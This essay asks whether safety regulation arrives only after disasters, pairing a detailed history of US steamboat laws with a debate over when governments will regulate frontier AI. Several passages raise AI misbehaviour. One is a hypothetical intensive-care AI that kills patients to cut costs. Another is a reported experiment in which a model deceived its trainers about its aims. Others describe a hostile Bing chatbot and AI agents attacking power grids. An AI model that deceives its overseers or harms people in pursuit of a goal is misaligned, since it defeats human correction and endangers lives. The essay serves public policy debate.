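# Does safety regulation come only after disasters? The historical record and what it means for AI

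## How a disaster turns into a safety rule

Safety regulation is the body of law that governs dangerous activities, such as running a steam boiler, flying passengers, selling a medicine or operating a chemical plant. It sets who may do these things, on what conditions, and who checks. Much of it dates from the months after a catastrophe. Engineers and aviators say that safety rules are "written in blood", and people now apply the saying to artificial intelligence, some as a warning and others as a forecast. On this view, governments will seriously regulate the most capable AI systems only after a disaster. A disaster here means a sudden event that kills many people or does comparable damage, which can include a financial crash.

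### Three claims in one saying

The saying is hard to test as it stands because it combines three claims. The first is that safety laws tend to pass soon after a disaster. The second is that a disaster usually leads to a law. The third is that legislators will not act unless a disaster has already happened.

Safety rules may come soon after disasters, disasters may usually produce rules, and rules may require disasters. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. If boilers burst every month, any boiler law will come within weeks of an explosion, even if nearly all explosions lead to nothing and the legislature would have acted anyway. In an industry with two accidents in fifty years, each accident might lead to a new law while the other forty laws come from engineers' forecasts or newspaper investigations. Disasters produce rules there, but most rules neither follow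 disasters nor require them. Legislators might also regulate hazards only after they have killed people, ignore most of the deaths, and finally act twenty years after the worst accident, when an election brings in a different party. In that case rules require disasters, but a typical disaster produces none and the law arrives long after the event.

The three claims also call for different evidence. Someone who starts from a list of famous safety laws and looks back for a cause will nearly always find a disaster, but this tests only the claim about timing. Testing whether disasters produce rules requires starting from a list of disasters and counting those that changed little. The claim that disasters are necessary is the easiest to refute, at least in its strict form, because one well-documented set of rules that came before any disaster of its kind is enough. It also matters most for AI,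 because if it is false, governments can choose to make rules before a disaster happens.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The best-known account of how an event becomes a law comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials start to see a condition as a problem because the statistics get worse, an existing programme fails, or there is a disaster. In the proposal stream, which Kingdon called the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and pressure groups draft and redraft solutions, often for years and often before anybody in power has asked for one. The politics stream is made up of elections, changes of personnel, the public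 mood and the balance of organised interests. A law becomes possible when the three streams come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly because attention shifts, the people who cared change jobs, or legislators decide that they have dealt with the matter.

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied the kind of event that can open such a window. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or points to greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. The timing matters because when harm builds up slowly, officials and the industry tend to know first and can decide how to present it. After an explosion in a harbour, they find out when everyone else does, and critics who have been ignored for years can point to the wreckage. But Birkland found that the effect varied by field. American earthquakes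 led to work on prevention because a community of seismologists and engineers was ready to use them to press for it. Hurricanes had no similarly organised community, and Congress mostly discussed relief money.

A ready proposal matters because finding out why something fails, and what test would catch the fault beforehand, can take years, while the window for passing a rule may last a few weeks. Legislators then pass either an existing proposal or something they can write quickly, which tends to contain broad duties and few numbers. Kingdon's model also gives some reason to doubt two of the three claims. A disaster supplies only the problem, so it should produce no rule without a proposal and favourable politics. Bad statistics or a change of government can also open a window, so rules should not strictly need a disaster.

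### Steamboats: three disasters and three laws

The first federal safety regulation in the United States covered steamboats. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful one in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American boat came in 1816. Few people at the time understood the mechanical cause. On most boats, the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. Crews kept the fires going at the landing to save time, so the water level in the boilers fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that this is why boilers burst overwhelmingly at or near the docks.

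*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, draws lessons for AI from the history of steamboats. It presents that history as three disasters and three laws. On 25 April 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* had just left the shore near Cincinnati when all four of its boilers burst at once. About 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety Act on 7 July, 73 days later.

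John G. Burke's 1966 history, the older standard account, gives the *Moselle* a smaller role. As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, Burke argued that years of public outcry and the efforts of scientists gradually weakened the belief that owners' self-interest was enough protection. The dates fit Burke's account better. The *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13, and a House bill failed soon afterwards. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis. Again no law followed, but the Treasury Secretary paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded.

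The Institute reported to the House in 1836. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, it recommended a system of inspection and certificates, penalties, and minimum standards for equipment, operation and crews. President Jackson had already asked for a law in 1833, and his successor Van Buren asked again. Brockman, in a book on the episode, dates the first version of the bill to December 1837. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not act until the *Moselle* blew up in April. Everything Kingdon's model calls for was therefore in place before the explosion except a House majority, which the explosion produced. We don't know how much longer the House would have waited without it.

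Scholars disagree about why it took so long. Burke thought that Americans of the time considered private business beyond federal control. Mashaw (2008) finds the evidence for that rather weak. A House committee that drafted a steamboat bill in 1832 moved quickly past the constitutional question, but worried that Congress did not know enough about boilers to say how they should be built. On this reading, the law was delayed because Congress lacked a usable proposal. That fits the years up to 1836 better than the next two, when the House had the Institute's findings and still did nothing.

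The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* was a weak law. When an owner applied for an inspector, a federal district judge appointed one. The owner paid the inspector five dollars a visit, and the inspector certified that in his opinion the boilers were "sound and fit for use". Congress specified no test or pressure limit and assigned nobody to supervise the inspectors. It relied instead on punishment after accidents. Crew whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and the law presumed the owner negligent whenever a boiler burst. Of the Franklin Institute's three parts, Congress included inspection and penalties but left out most of the standards. It also left out the best idea in the 1832 bill, a hydrostatic test every three months, in which the inspector pumps the boiler full of water at well above its working pressure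 to see whether it holds.

Langlois and colleagues judged that without such a test even a careful inspection was close to useless. Victims seldom sued, partly because the typical owner had no money to pay them. Langlois and colleagues also counted boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860, divided them by the miles that passengers and crew travelled, and looked for a break in the trend after each law, allowing for the age of the fleet and for crowding. They found no break after 1838.

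The second pairing in the law review note is the *Henry Clay* and the Act of 1852. On 28 July 1852 the boat was racing a rival on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats when it caught fire near New York City, and at least 70 people died. (The note wrongly calls the fire an explosion.) Congress passed a much stronger law 33 days later, on 30 August. The fire may well have determined when Congress voted, but it can hardly account for most of the law's contents, so the note's view that Congress acted in haste under public pressure is doubtful. *A Bill To amend an act*, introduced in the House in January 1844, would already have set qualifications for engineers. By 1848, Mashaw reports, Congress was seriously considering a new law, and the Commissioner of Patents had gathered objections to the old one from customs collectors and others. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of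 1852*, counts seven boiler explosions with more than 700 dead in the eight months before the new Act. The Act itself has over forty sections and specifies boiler pressures down to the pound, which probably took more than 33 days to write.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* notes that several wrecks between 1847 and 1852 were deadlier than the *Henry Clay*. It suggests that the *Henry Clay* became national news because it burned near a major city with wealthy and prominent people on board. It also infers that an inspector thought two lifeboats were enough for 500 passengers. The text of the 1838 Act points to a simpler explanation, which is that Congress had set lifeboat numbers only for vessels at sea and on certain lakes, not for those on rivers like the Hudson.

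In 1852 Congress added numerical standards to the law. Inspectors now had to test the boilers of passenger steamers every year at one and a half times their working pressure, which the Act capped at 110 pounds per square inch for new high-pressure boilers of standard size. Every boat needed a way to feed its boilers even when it wasn't moving, which addressed the cause of the dockside explosions. Engineers and pilots needed a yearly licence, which inspectors could revoke. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the President and paid by the Treasury, met at least once a year to agree on common rules. The law review note criticizes the Act for having no central regulatory body. That understates the role of the supervising inspectors, whom Mashaw sees as an early version of the modern regulatory commission, though local boards still did most of the inspecting.

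This time the explosion rate fell below its earlier trend. From 1853 to 1860 it averaged a little over a third of what Langlois and colleagues projected from that trend. The law was probably not the only cause. Explosions per mile had already fallen by about four-fifths between the late 1820s and the years around 1850, with no effective federal regulation, and pumps that ran independently of the engine had spread just before the Act passed. The law also exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats and all steamers under 150 tons, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, and Congress dropped the presumption of negligence at the owners' urging.

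The worst disaster, however, happened to a boat that the law did cover. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Over 1,700 died. The boat was grossly overloaded and had a badly patched boiler. In 1852 Congress had forbidden unsafe boilers and set a penalty for carrying more passengers than the inspectors' certificate allowed, where it gave a limit. Enforcement had failed, and the Act of February 1871 dealt mainly with that. It brought the inspectors into one federal service with uniform qualifications, extended licensing to masters and other officers, and let inspectors limit passengers by the size of the vessel. Congress went on strengthening the service's powers, mostly after further disasters, as the entry on the *Steamboat Act of 1852* records.

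The *Sultana* doesn't fit the pattern of disaster and response well. Its sinking killed 1,700 people on the Mississippi, but the next law came nearly six years later, compared with 33 days after some 70 people died on the Hudson. The *Sultana* sank twelve days after Lincoln's death, as the Civil War was ending, when newspapers were also covering those events.

Steamboats also show that the timing of a law is weak evidence of what caused it. Boilers exploded on the western rivers every year from 1825 to 1860, and a correspondent of Scientific American remembered three explosions in a single week that together killed more than 200 people. A law passed at any time in those years would have come shortly after a disaster.

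### Four questions to ask of any safety regime

A safety regime is a standing set of rules with a body that can inspect, license or stop an activity, or punish those who break the rules. Four questions help establish what part a disaster played in creating one.

1. What rules existed before? Alabama had required steamboat inspections since 1826, and Louisiana and Kentucky also legislated before Congress did, but a state could not effectively regulate boats that crossed its borders.
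2. What event came first? It may have been a disaster, a narrow escape, a published scandal or nothing in particular, and earlier disasters that led to no law belong in the answer too.
3. Was a proposal already waiting? If so, the disaster may have decided when the law passed and had little to do with what was in it.
4. Did the event found the regime or tighten it? Tightening is usually easier, because the inspectors, the legal powers and the habit of obeying them are already there.

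The last question does not always have a clear answer. Congress made federal steamboat rules in 1838 but created no standing body to apply them until 1852, so the regime took fourteen years to found. The Act of 1871 later tightened it. Whether dated to 1838 or 1852, the regime was disaster-first, meaning that it was founded after disasters of the kind it was meant to prevent.

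## Two predictions: AI rules will wait for a disaster, or they need not

Some people who follow AI policy expect AI regulation to take the same course as steamboat regulation, with governments doing little until a great many people have died or an economy has collapsed. Others think governments can act on warnings alone, and that AI differs from steamboat boilers in ways that make this more likely. Both groups include people who think AI could lead to human extinction, so their disagreement is mostly about politics.

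### Waiting for a Chernobyl

The bluntest statement that rules will wait for a disaster comes second-hand from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He has more than once retold what the head of a leading AI company said to him in private. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he recalls that the executive thought the scenarios so grim that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor accident in Soviet Ukraine, "because that would get governments to regulate".

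Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes a longer version from a podcast, in which the executive compares two futures. In one, a Chernobyl-scale disaster makes governments step in. In the other, they stay out, and a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe follows. He sees no future in which governments step in before a disaster, so he is making the strongest of the three claims in "written in blood", that rules require disasters.

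This forecast is hard to weigh. Russell doesn't name the executive, so readers can't ask him what he would count as regulation. The head of an AI company knows what his industry tells legislators, but he has no special knowledge of how legislatures behave. The forecast is also comfortable for him, because if only a disaster can bring rules, it hardly matters whether his company lobbies for or against them.

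NDTV and Gardels both treat the prediction as Russell's own, but he doesn't act as if he fully believes it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives. He said he had come because it helps if governments understand the issue (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). If he were sure that only a catastrophe could move governments, he would have had little reason to go.

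In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the *Guardian* that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He described an AI-powered attack on energy systems, not necessarily a nuclear accident. AI agents might launch it on their own or at the direction of hostile people, and it would cause a long power failure or bring down the world financial system. He thought the world could recover and that the shock would make leaders other than President Trump "sit up and take notice".

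Hinton's claim is weaker than the executive's. He said that such an event "may be enough" to make people pay attention, which allows that it might not be enough or that something else could have the same effect. Later that month he told Channel 4 News that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity but that people could still do a lot to prevent it, as Kennedy (2026) reported in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. His forecast of a disaster does have a deadline, the end of 2027.

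The executive's prediction has no such clear test, because it depends on what counts as a rule. Bove notes that China and the European Union have already taken a stricter approach to AI than the United States or India. If any rule counts, the prediction has already failed. It can still hold only if it is limited to "serious" or "effective" rules, but then its defenders can dismiss every existing law as falling short. A fairer test is whether a government has set up a safety regime for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

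### Why rules might need a disaster

The pessimistic prediction rests on a familiar political mechanism. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires outside auditors to examine every frontier model before release. A handful of companies would have to pay fees, delay releases by months and disclose secrets. Each has lawyers and lobbyists and can estimate its losses. Everyone else would get a slightly lower chance of an event that has never happened, and few people would write to their representative about that. The political scientist James Q. Wilson described this pattern in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He thought that such laws do pass, but usually when a skilled advocate can rouse the public with a scandal or a crisis.

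Every year without a catastrophe also adds to the companies' safety record and makes the critics who predicted trouble look like alarmists. Supporters of a law that works have the same problem, since nobody can identify the people it saved. A disaster quickly shifts the balance toward the critics, because the victims can be identified, their families have as much at stake as the companies do, and the companies no longer have a clean record.

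Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop but can't do it alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would fire them. If he is right, voluntary restraint won't replace regulation in the meantime. But his view also weakens the argument that lobbying will delay regulation. According to Russell in Gardels, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. Companies that want a rule to bind their rivals should resist it less than the steamboat owners did in 1852.

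It is uncertain how much less, because a company can sincerely support regulation in general and still oppose every bill that would slow it down. Fortune (2023) reported that many of the technology giants that had resisted earlier proposals favoured AI legislation by 2023, alongside arguments that it should be "balanced" so as not to suppress innovation.

### Acting on warnings alone

David Krueger gave the most direct reply to all this in August 2026, in a post called *Warning Shots: A Theory*. In debates on AI, a warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. Krueger, a former Cambridge professor, spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.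 He had heard many people say that governments would do nothing until AI caused a disaster like Chernobyl, and some say they hoped for one.

Krueger disagrees, partly because he has seen worry about AI spread for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026, without a catastrophe. Job losses could also turn the public against AI, even if no system ever escapes human control. He thinks most people care but haven't been paying attention or don't understand the situation. Public statements by experts and less harmful incidents can change that. He adds that people regularly get worked up about things that matter much less.

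Krueger's impression is that concern has grown, but concern doesn't always produce a law. People complained about steamboat boilers for years before the 1838 law.

Krueger's newer argument is that steamboats and similar industries are the wrong comparison for AI. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster in those industries because their own lives weren't clearly at risk. Some may have preferred to do nothing until public outcry forced them to act. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including the politicians, and a smaller disaster might not come first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. Krueger prefers to compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

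The nuclear example supports his case less than he suggests. The governments that foresaw what an atomic bomb could do tried to build one. Krueger also points out that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament and disagreed only on the details. But by then two cities had been destroyed, and the talks still failed. Leaders who see AI as a matter of survival might likewise decide that they have to get it before their rivals do. In his interview with Kennedy, Hinton was unconvinced by the same argument, that Anthropic should press on in case China gets there first.

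Krueger's argument also requires politicians to believe in the danger, and many apparently don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AIs under control. People in the industry, meanwhile, regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise the chief executive of Google for arguing that the risk of human extinction is "actually pretty high" but that humanity becomes more likely to rally as the risk rises. If the companies and the government each expect the other to deal with the danger, it could grow much greater before anyone acts.

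A reader who commented on Krueger's post doubted that people would reason their way to alarm. The reader argued that many beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens, and that people find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from abstract predictions. This is probably the best objection to Krueger, because if it is right, someone can accept every step of his argument and still do nothing about it. But the reader thought that a detailed scenario, a short film or even a video game might be enough to make people feel the danger without a real disaster.

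### When nobody understands the disaster

Krueger and the company executive disagree about whether AI rules will come only after a disaster. Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that a disaster would be enough to bring them. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) attacks a hope she has often heard from her own side, that a smaller AI disaster will convince everyone the campaigners were right, after which rules will follow easily. She finds it callous to hope for this and thinks it wouldn't work.

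Her main example is an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and calculates that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead. It kills several thousand people, and the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a bad software update, while the family of one victim suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some people don't believe the finding, and others start a debate about end-of-life care.

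In Elmore's account, an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would be evidence of danger, they recognise it quickly, and it points to something they can do next. She thinks AI has already produced warnings that failed. She says campaigners had long agreed that they would want AI development shut down if a model ever deceived its trainers about its aims. When an experiment at Anthropic found something like this, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the opportunity to act was lost.

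The hospital story is somewhat slanted, because Elmore chose a disaster with an obscure cause. Birkland's focusing events are much easier to interpret, and Hinton's blackout would fall between the two. Everybody would notice the blackout immediately, but finding the cause might take weeks. If hostile people had directed the AI, the public might well blame them, and the law that followed could deal with sabotage or the power grid without regulating AI models.

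Smaller incidents are even easier to explain away. When an AI system misbehaves and nobody gets hurt, people disagree over whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. Companies may also remove the evidence without explaining it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that developers respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, and that nobody can say in detail what went wrong inside it. By contrast, the Franklin Institute could blow up boilers in a quarry until it understood them. *The Lemoine Effect*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns that no single event may ever cause enough alarm, and urges governments to act on the ordinary warnings they already have.

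Elmore concludes that campaigners should work to persuade people now, whichever prediction is right. Persuasion is how to get rules before a disaster if that is possible, and if it isn't, persuading people beforehand determines whether they understand the disaster when it comes. This fits what Birkland found about American earthquakes, though he was describing organised specialists and Elmore mainly wants to prepare the public.

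One commenter on her post thought campaigners should still use somewhat different tactics depending on which prediction was right. If laws can be passed only in short bursts, campaigners should hold some proposals in reserve, avoid using up their credibility too early and build relationships with officials before pressing for change. Elmore agreed, but added that none of this would work unless people did the slow work of persuasion in the meantime.

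Some proposals are ready. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which independent experts use companies' confidential information to check their claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors deeper access and relies less on what companies say. The top two aren't yet feasible, including the level at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A legislature that acted next month could therefore require audits, but it couldn't get the strongest kind even if the public demanded it.

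### What the record can test

The history of other industries can't settle what governments will do about AI, but it can test the general beliefs behind these predictions. One of these is about how often safety rules came before disasters. If governments have repeatedly set up safety regimes before any disaster of the relevant kind, the executive who spoke to Russell is wrong about governments in general and would need to show why AI is different. If such cases are rare and odd, the executive is close to right, and Krueger has to rely heavily on AI being a special threat to the people in power.

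Laws that followed near-misses, newspaper investigations or scandals would also support the view that regulation requires people to feel a danger but doesn't require many deaths. The effect of having proposals ready is harder to measure, because it means comparing the contents of laws passed after disasters when a proposal already existed with those passed after similar disasters when none did. The steamboat record is mixed, since Congress had the Franklin Institute's proposals in 1838 but used only part of them.

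## The case for learning from harm as it appears

Krueger and Elmore both want AI rules before a disaster, but many people who study risk think early rules are usually a mistake, for AI as for most technologies. They prefer trial-and-error regulation, in which a government allows an activity, watches for harm, and writes rules against the harms that appear. They expect smaller accidents to come before any catastrophe, and they think regulators learn more from those accidents than from trying to imagine everything that could go wrong.

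### Wildavsky and the steam engine

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the fullest version of the argument in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). He had already defended the idea in a letter to *American Scientist*, written on 1 April 1979, four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. He called the letter *Trial Without Error*, his name for the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that nobody can give that guarantee in advance, so the demand would stop nuclear power and everything else that was new, and would have stopped the steam engine.

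The steamboat record partly supports his view, since steamboat travel had become much safer before Congress passed an effective boiler law. But that improvement drew on experience from accidents that killed passengers.

Wildavsky distinguished two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means that a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, for example by banning the sale of a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with dangers after they appear, and his example was an industry that can quickly make new drugs for new diseases. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky argued that anticipation works better only if the authorities know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. They rarely know all this, because the harms that people can imagine vastly outnumber those that occur. Money spent guarding against harms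 that never occur is then unavailable for dealing with unexpected ones.

A ban on risky steps can also block improvements in safety. The economist John Semmens retold the book's example of a jogger in *Book Review* (1989), written for the Foundation for Economic Education. A person is more likely to die during an hour of running than during an hour of rest, but regular running tends to lengthen life. A regulator who considered only the risk during that hour would forbid running.

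Wildavsky also thought that wealth protects people against dangers they haven't foreseen. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with his son Adam, cites an estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces the risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts his comparison, in the book, of two earthquakes of similar strength. The one in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while the one in Managua a year later killed thousands. Wealth doesn't explain the whole difference, though. California had been tightening its building codes since an earthquake in Long Beach in 1933, so Los Angeles also benefited from rules, though ones learned from an earlier disaster.

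Wildavsky accepted some prevention. In his 1979 letter, he said the choice was about balance, and that a resilient energy policy would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms. The book was stricter, preferring anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it, according to Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990).

Short, a sociologist, admired the book but thought its conclusion could be dangerous. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who suffered from the errors. He also assumed that companies' short-term interests would lead them to learn from accidents, which research had often contradicted. Short pointed out that many hazards are discovered only because somebody, often a government acting in advance, monitors public health. And some damage may pass a threshold beyond which recovery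 is impossible, in which case resilience does not help.

### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a problem with waiting for evidence. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they do, other technologies, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to alter, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, whole societies depended on cars.

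Opponents of early rules often cite the first half of this dilemma, but the second half is an equally strong argument against waiting. Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they could find quickly and undo easily.

The philosopher Croy found a gap in this advice. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can say how much is worth spending without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Someone in 1908 who couldn't predict smog couldn't have budgeted for monitoring it. Croy answered that complete ignorance is rare. An engineer in 1990 could say a good deal about the effects of electric cars because people already had long experience with cars. How long regulators should wait therefore depends on how much they can already predict, which varies from one technology to another.

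### Spaceflight: a law that requires waiting

Congress came close to writing trial and error into law with the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. The Act gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over the safety of commercial human spaceflight during launch and re-entry, but barred it for eight years from making most rules to protect the people on board. People in the industry call this ban the "learning period". According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, Congress did not want to stifle a new business and preferred to wait until enough flights had shown which rules were needed.

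The law has an exception for harm that has already appeared. The FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed or permitted flight, or that contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of one. The FAA can therefore act after a near-miss, but not on a fault that engineers have found only through analysis. It can also set requirements for the crew's qualifications, medical screening and life support, because it counts the crew as part of the system that protects the public (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Passengers need only give informed consent after the company tells them the risks in writing.

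Congress has stretched the original eight years to 23. According to a Congressional Research Service list, it moved the end date to October 2015, then October 2023, then January 2024. Several short extensions carried it to 1 January 2025, and a defence Act passed in December 2024 set the present date of 1 January 2028, which the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page confirms. The FAA may begin to propose rules only then, so binding ones would come later.

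By May 2025 no passenger had died on a commercial spaceflight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. One crew member had died, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight in 2014. In 2015 Congress extended the learning period by eight years.

That safety record is hard to interpret. Commercial flights began much later than Congress had expected, so for years the FAA had few or none to learn from. Congress had set the learning period as a number of years, even though its reasoning was based on a number of flights. The policy is easier to defend for other reasons. A spacecraft carries a handful of people who have agreed to the danger, and everyone knows immediately if it crashes. The learning period also never applied to the safety of people on the ground, whom the FAA protects by requiring companies to get a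 licence before they launch.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity or the internet, it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it.

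Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI capability has little effect until companies have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work. These changes are slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because they could put cars into harder conditions only after the cars had done well in easier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same elsewhere. For example, they argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

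They therefore think regulators can act as dangerous uses appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators added new curbs on trading afterwards. They also warn that early rules can lock in the wrong categories. A law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", although one program decides claims and another only reads scanned forms.

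Self-driving cars support the argument less well than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They say that regulators used a light touch, backed by the threat of revoking a company's licence, and that losing its licence was a large part of why Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo. But regulators could make that threat only because they already required companies to have a licence.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They don't rule out precaution, but say it needs a stronger justification because it restricts people before anyone knows whether the harm will come. The justification must be stronger still if the burden falls on companies that make a tool rather than on those who misuse it, or if the government bypasses the normal legislative process. They also doubt that restrictions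 on AI would achieve much, because rivals can match the best models within months and anyone can download and run open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use those months to strengthen hospitals, power grids and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the slow spread of AI through organisations does not protect anyone from criminals, because attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt it. They rely instead on defenders having the same tools, as happened with earlier software that searches for security flaws. They admit that the transition to internet security was painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and that the AI transition won't be smooth by default either.

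Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, answered an earlier version of their case in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), arguing that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already act on pandemics and climate change without knowing the exact probabilities. Where a catastrophe is possible, Tokson would choose the policy with the least bad worst case.

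### Releasing models in stages

AI companies also use a form of trial and error. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company later made gradual release a general policy. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that society needs time to adapt to AI and that nobody can discover every use and abuse of a model in a laboratory.

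The early Bing chatbot supports that last point. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Microsoft's testers evidently hadn't expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. In long conversations it became erratic and hostile. Users published what it had written, and within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Microsoft could do that because the chatbot ran on its own servers. OpenAI had let people download each version of GPT-2, so it could hold back the next version but couldn't recall those it had already released. Developers can't recall today's open-weight models either. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such models because they help defenders and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but this policy makes mistakes harder to correct in the model itself and relies more on defences elsewhere.

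Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, drawing heavily on Wildavsky. In 2024 he proposed a learning period for AI, during which Congress would hold off many new AI-specific rules. The spaceflight law is only a partial precedent, because space passengers sign a form, whereas an AI system can harm people who have never used it. Those people are more like the people on the ground, whom the FAA protects in advance.

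### What trial and error requires

The argument works only if harms start small, people notice them, investigators can trace them to a cause, and someone can correct that cause in time. The harms from the Bing chatbot met all four conditions. The argument's defenders claim that some of these conditions hold for AI in general, but they don't claim that all of them do.

Narayanan and Kapoor are most confident that harms will start small. They base this on how organisations adopt technology, trusting a system with minor tasks before major ones. This is a good reason to expect small accidents first, but a weaker one for misuse, as they concede. It also assumes that a system that behaves well in minor tasks will keep doing so in major ones. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

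Some harms from AI may go unnoticed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies on news reports and so misses whatever journalists don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and make developers disclose more. These measures are also rules, and they have to be in place before a harm occurs if anyone is to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think both sides of the debate can also support auditing.

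Proponents of this approach expect harms to be easier to trace to a cause for some uses of AI than for others. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually find out what failed. But after years of study, researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

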